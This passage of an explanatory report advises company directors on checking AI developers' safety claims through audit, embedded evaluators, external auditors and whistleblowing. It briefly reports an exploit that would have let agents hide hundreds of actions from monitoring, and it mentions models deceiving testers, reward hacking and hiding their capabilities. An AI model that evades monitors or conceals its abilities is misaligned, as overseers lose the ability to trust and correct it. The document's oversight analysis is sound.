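The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade what companies do as well as what they promise. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded companies on public evidence and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Governance and accountability grade, July 2026 |
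|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The grade is based on four indicators. One is the company's structure and mandate, and the other three are about whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. None of the four is specifically about whether directors get information that management does not control. This may partly explain why Anthropic was graded higher than OpenAI despite scoring far lower for board oversight in the framework study. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

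The grades are less useful to a director than the recommendations that come with them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, which interprets test results. The institute also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind had the power to halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers set up internal audit teams, which banks and most listed companies already have. Members of these teams are employees who report to the directors, usually through the audit committee. The board normally approves the hiring and dismissal of a team's head, so executives can't easily remove one whose findings they dislike. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how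 large a risk is.

The auditors could look for several weaknesses in an AI developer's tests. The developer may never have tested for a particular ability, so auditors could examine how staff chose the tests and compare the tests with other developers'. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later results from early ones, which would help directors decide how much weight to give the early results. People who build a model often evaluate it too and want it released, so auditors could attend their discussions and challenge convenient interpretations. Auditors with enough technical skill could also test whether a model hides what it can do.

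Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own framework. A pause is expensive, which gives everyone involved a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors can interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether anyone seriously considered pausing.

Internal audit often fails because executives find informal ways to influence the auditors, who work alongside them and may want a promotion. A team under executives' control could be worse than none, since its approval would reassure directors who might otherwise have asked questions. Suitable auditors are also hard to find, because few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and most auditors come from finance.

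When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team, and judging by their frameworks, hardly any had taken up Schuett's proposal by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues later found that seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework required independent internal audit, but it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork. Anthropic had internal compliance reviews but no named audit team.

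### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have hired outsiders to test their models for years, but management usually decided what the testers could see. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic began giving independent evaluators employee-level access to its models in October, starting with METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets much the same conditions on evaluators' expertise and financial independence as the company's rules for outside reviews of Risk Reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

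METR has more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. METR can publish without permission, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design details. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

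The published assessments may still leave out a great deal. On 5 November, three days after Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross its threshold for accelerated research, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one reported in October. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers.

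Anthropic's directors can ask for the complete version, but they would still need help interpreting it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A board that wants METR's view should therefore ask METR directly rather than rely on management's account of it.

OpenAI had tried something similar in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company to examine its monitoring of AI agents. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to the Reuters report *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times. That two people found this in three weeks is good evidence that outsiders notice problems a company's own staff have missed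 or left unfixed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators published only a broad summary. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A director would want to read the full report and then have someone check the fixes.

The four organisations that OpenAI announced in November have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reported that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

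Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

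The reply is fair for a pilot, but a narrow scope is a problem for a board that relies on the results. The assessors may do excellent work on deception and learn nothing about, say, biological weapons, so the directors need to know which claims nobody outside management has examined.

Even evaluators with broad access don't have time to examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. His objection is strongest if the six are supposed to vouch for the whole company. They could probably examine one claim thoroughly if the board told them which claim its next decision depended on.

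### External auditors and employees

An evaluator tests a model, whereas an external auditor usually checks whether a company followed certain rules. Financial audits are possible because accounting has agreed standards for what counts as correct. AI safety has no comparable standards, so an auditor often has little to check against except the company's own framework.

G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored provided for a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers who check only procedure could confirm that staff ran every required test and not notice that the tests were too easy. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it followed its framework as a whole.

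Management will prefer to choose the auditor and receive the report first. The board could do both itself, as American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to do for financial audits. The board should also ask what else the auditor sells to the company.

A board can also learn about problems from employees, who may know of them long before an auditor arrives. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 90% for its whistleblowing arrangements, which include anonymous reports and protection from retaliation. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but didn't promise to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's policy reasonable as written, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

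Schuett suggests that employees could take their concerns to the internal auditors, who could then report to the board. The auditors could also check a complaint before directors acted on it, which nobody did with Sutskever's memo in 2023.

Whistleblowing has another weakness that legal protection can't fix. People seldom take a problem to the board if they don't realise it is serious. The OpenAI staff who saw the agents' messages in May 2026, for example, didn't realise that the problem was serious.

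### Checking one safety claim

Suppose a company's hacking threshold is a better than 50% chance that a model breaks into a well-defended network in ten attempts. Management tells the board that its model does not reach the threshold, based on a test in which the model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

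An internal auditor reads the logs and finds that the testers counted ten attempts as failures even though the software had crashed before the model could do anything. Without those attempts, the model succeeded in 2 of 40, or 5%, which raises its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts to 40%. Management's claim still holds, but by a smaller margin.

Outside evaluators then repeat the test with better tools and more time, and the model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts. At that 12% rate, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 72%, well above the threshold. Management may answer, perhaps correctly, that real attackers don't have such tools. The directors then have a specific disagreement to settle, rather than only a general assurance from management.

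An external auditor checking only procedure would have approved the original test, because staff ran it as the framework required. An employee might have told a director that a colleague had already got better results with other tools and that the team had left them out.

A director who has none of these checkers can still get a long way by asking management a few questions:

- How hard did the testers try to bring out the ability? In five of the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found no awareness that testing methods should match those of real attackers.
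- How often would the test miss the ability in a model that has it? If nobody has tried the test on models trained to hide a known skill, management does not know the error rate and should admit it.
- Who chose the tests, and did they choose them before seeing any results? A team that drops a test after the model does badly on it can make almost any model look safe.
- What result would have changed the conclusion? In the example, the model reaches the threshold at a success rate of about 6.7% an attempt, so four successes in 50 would have been enough. Management's claim depended on two attempts. The 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the original result could not rule out that the model was already over the threshold.

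The last question is the hardest to evade. If managers can't name a result that would have made them hold the model back, the test was not really part of their decision.

### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

The direct cost of checking is small for companies of this size. Twenty internal auditors at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.025% of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. The bigger drawback is that checking can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal audit could have added weeks or months to that by finding flaws in the methods.

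He replies that haste is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because a safety audit might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration. A better reply is that directors can limit the delay by having auditors examine the methods while the model is still in training.

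Companies also fear that evaluators will leak their secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had the visiting researchers escorted and kept their devices on its premises, and it now has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its assessors. The risk of leaks is a much weaker argument against internal auditors, who are employees, and it doesn't justify keeping a finding from directors.

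More checking can also leave directors with more reports than they can read. Schuett uses the term "assurance fatigue" for the effect of several checkers reporting separately, often in different terms. He recommends common definitions and, where possible, a joint report. The most useful page of that report for a part-time director would list where the checkers disagree with management or with one another.

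### Evidence from other industries

There is unusually good evidence for the objection that auditors depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half of the factories, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

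The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than a model's ability to deceive its testers. But a board could copy the whole arrangement by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a budget that executives don't control, and having someone else repeat a sample of their tests.

The evidence for internal audit is weaker because it comes mostly from comparing companies that chose to have it with companies that didn't. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls, better financial performance and lower perceived risk. In one, Paul Coram, Colin Ferguson and Robyn Moroney (2008) used a fraud survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Those with internal audit were more likely to detect and report fraud, and those that outsourced all of it did worse than those that kept some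 of the work in-house. This may be because careful organisations are more likely both to set up an audit team and to detect fraud.

Expert directors have a mixed record. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis of 2007–2008 and did worse during it. The study compared existing banks, so it can't establish that the experts caused the difference, but that explanation is plausible. Directors who understood the risks may have accepted them because they expected shareholders to profit. An AI researcher on a board could similarly find a flaw in a hacking test that her colleagues would miss and still vote to release the model.
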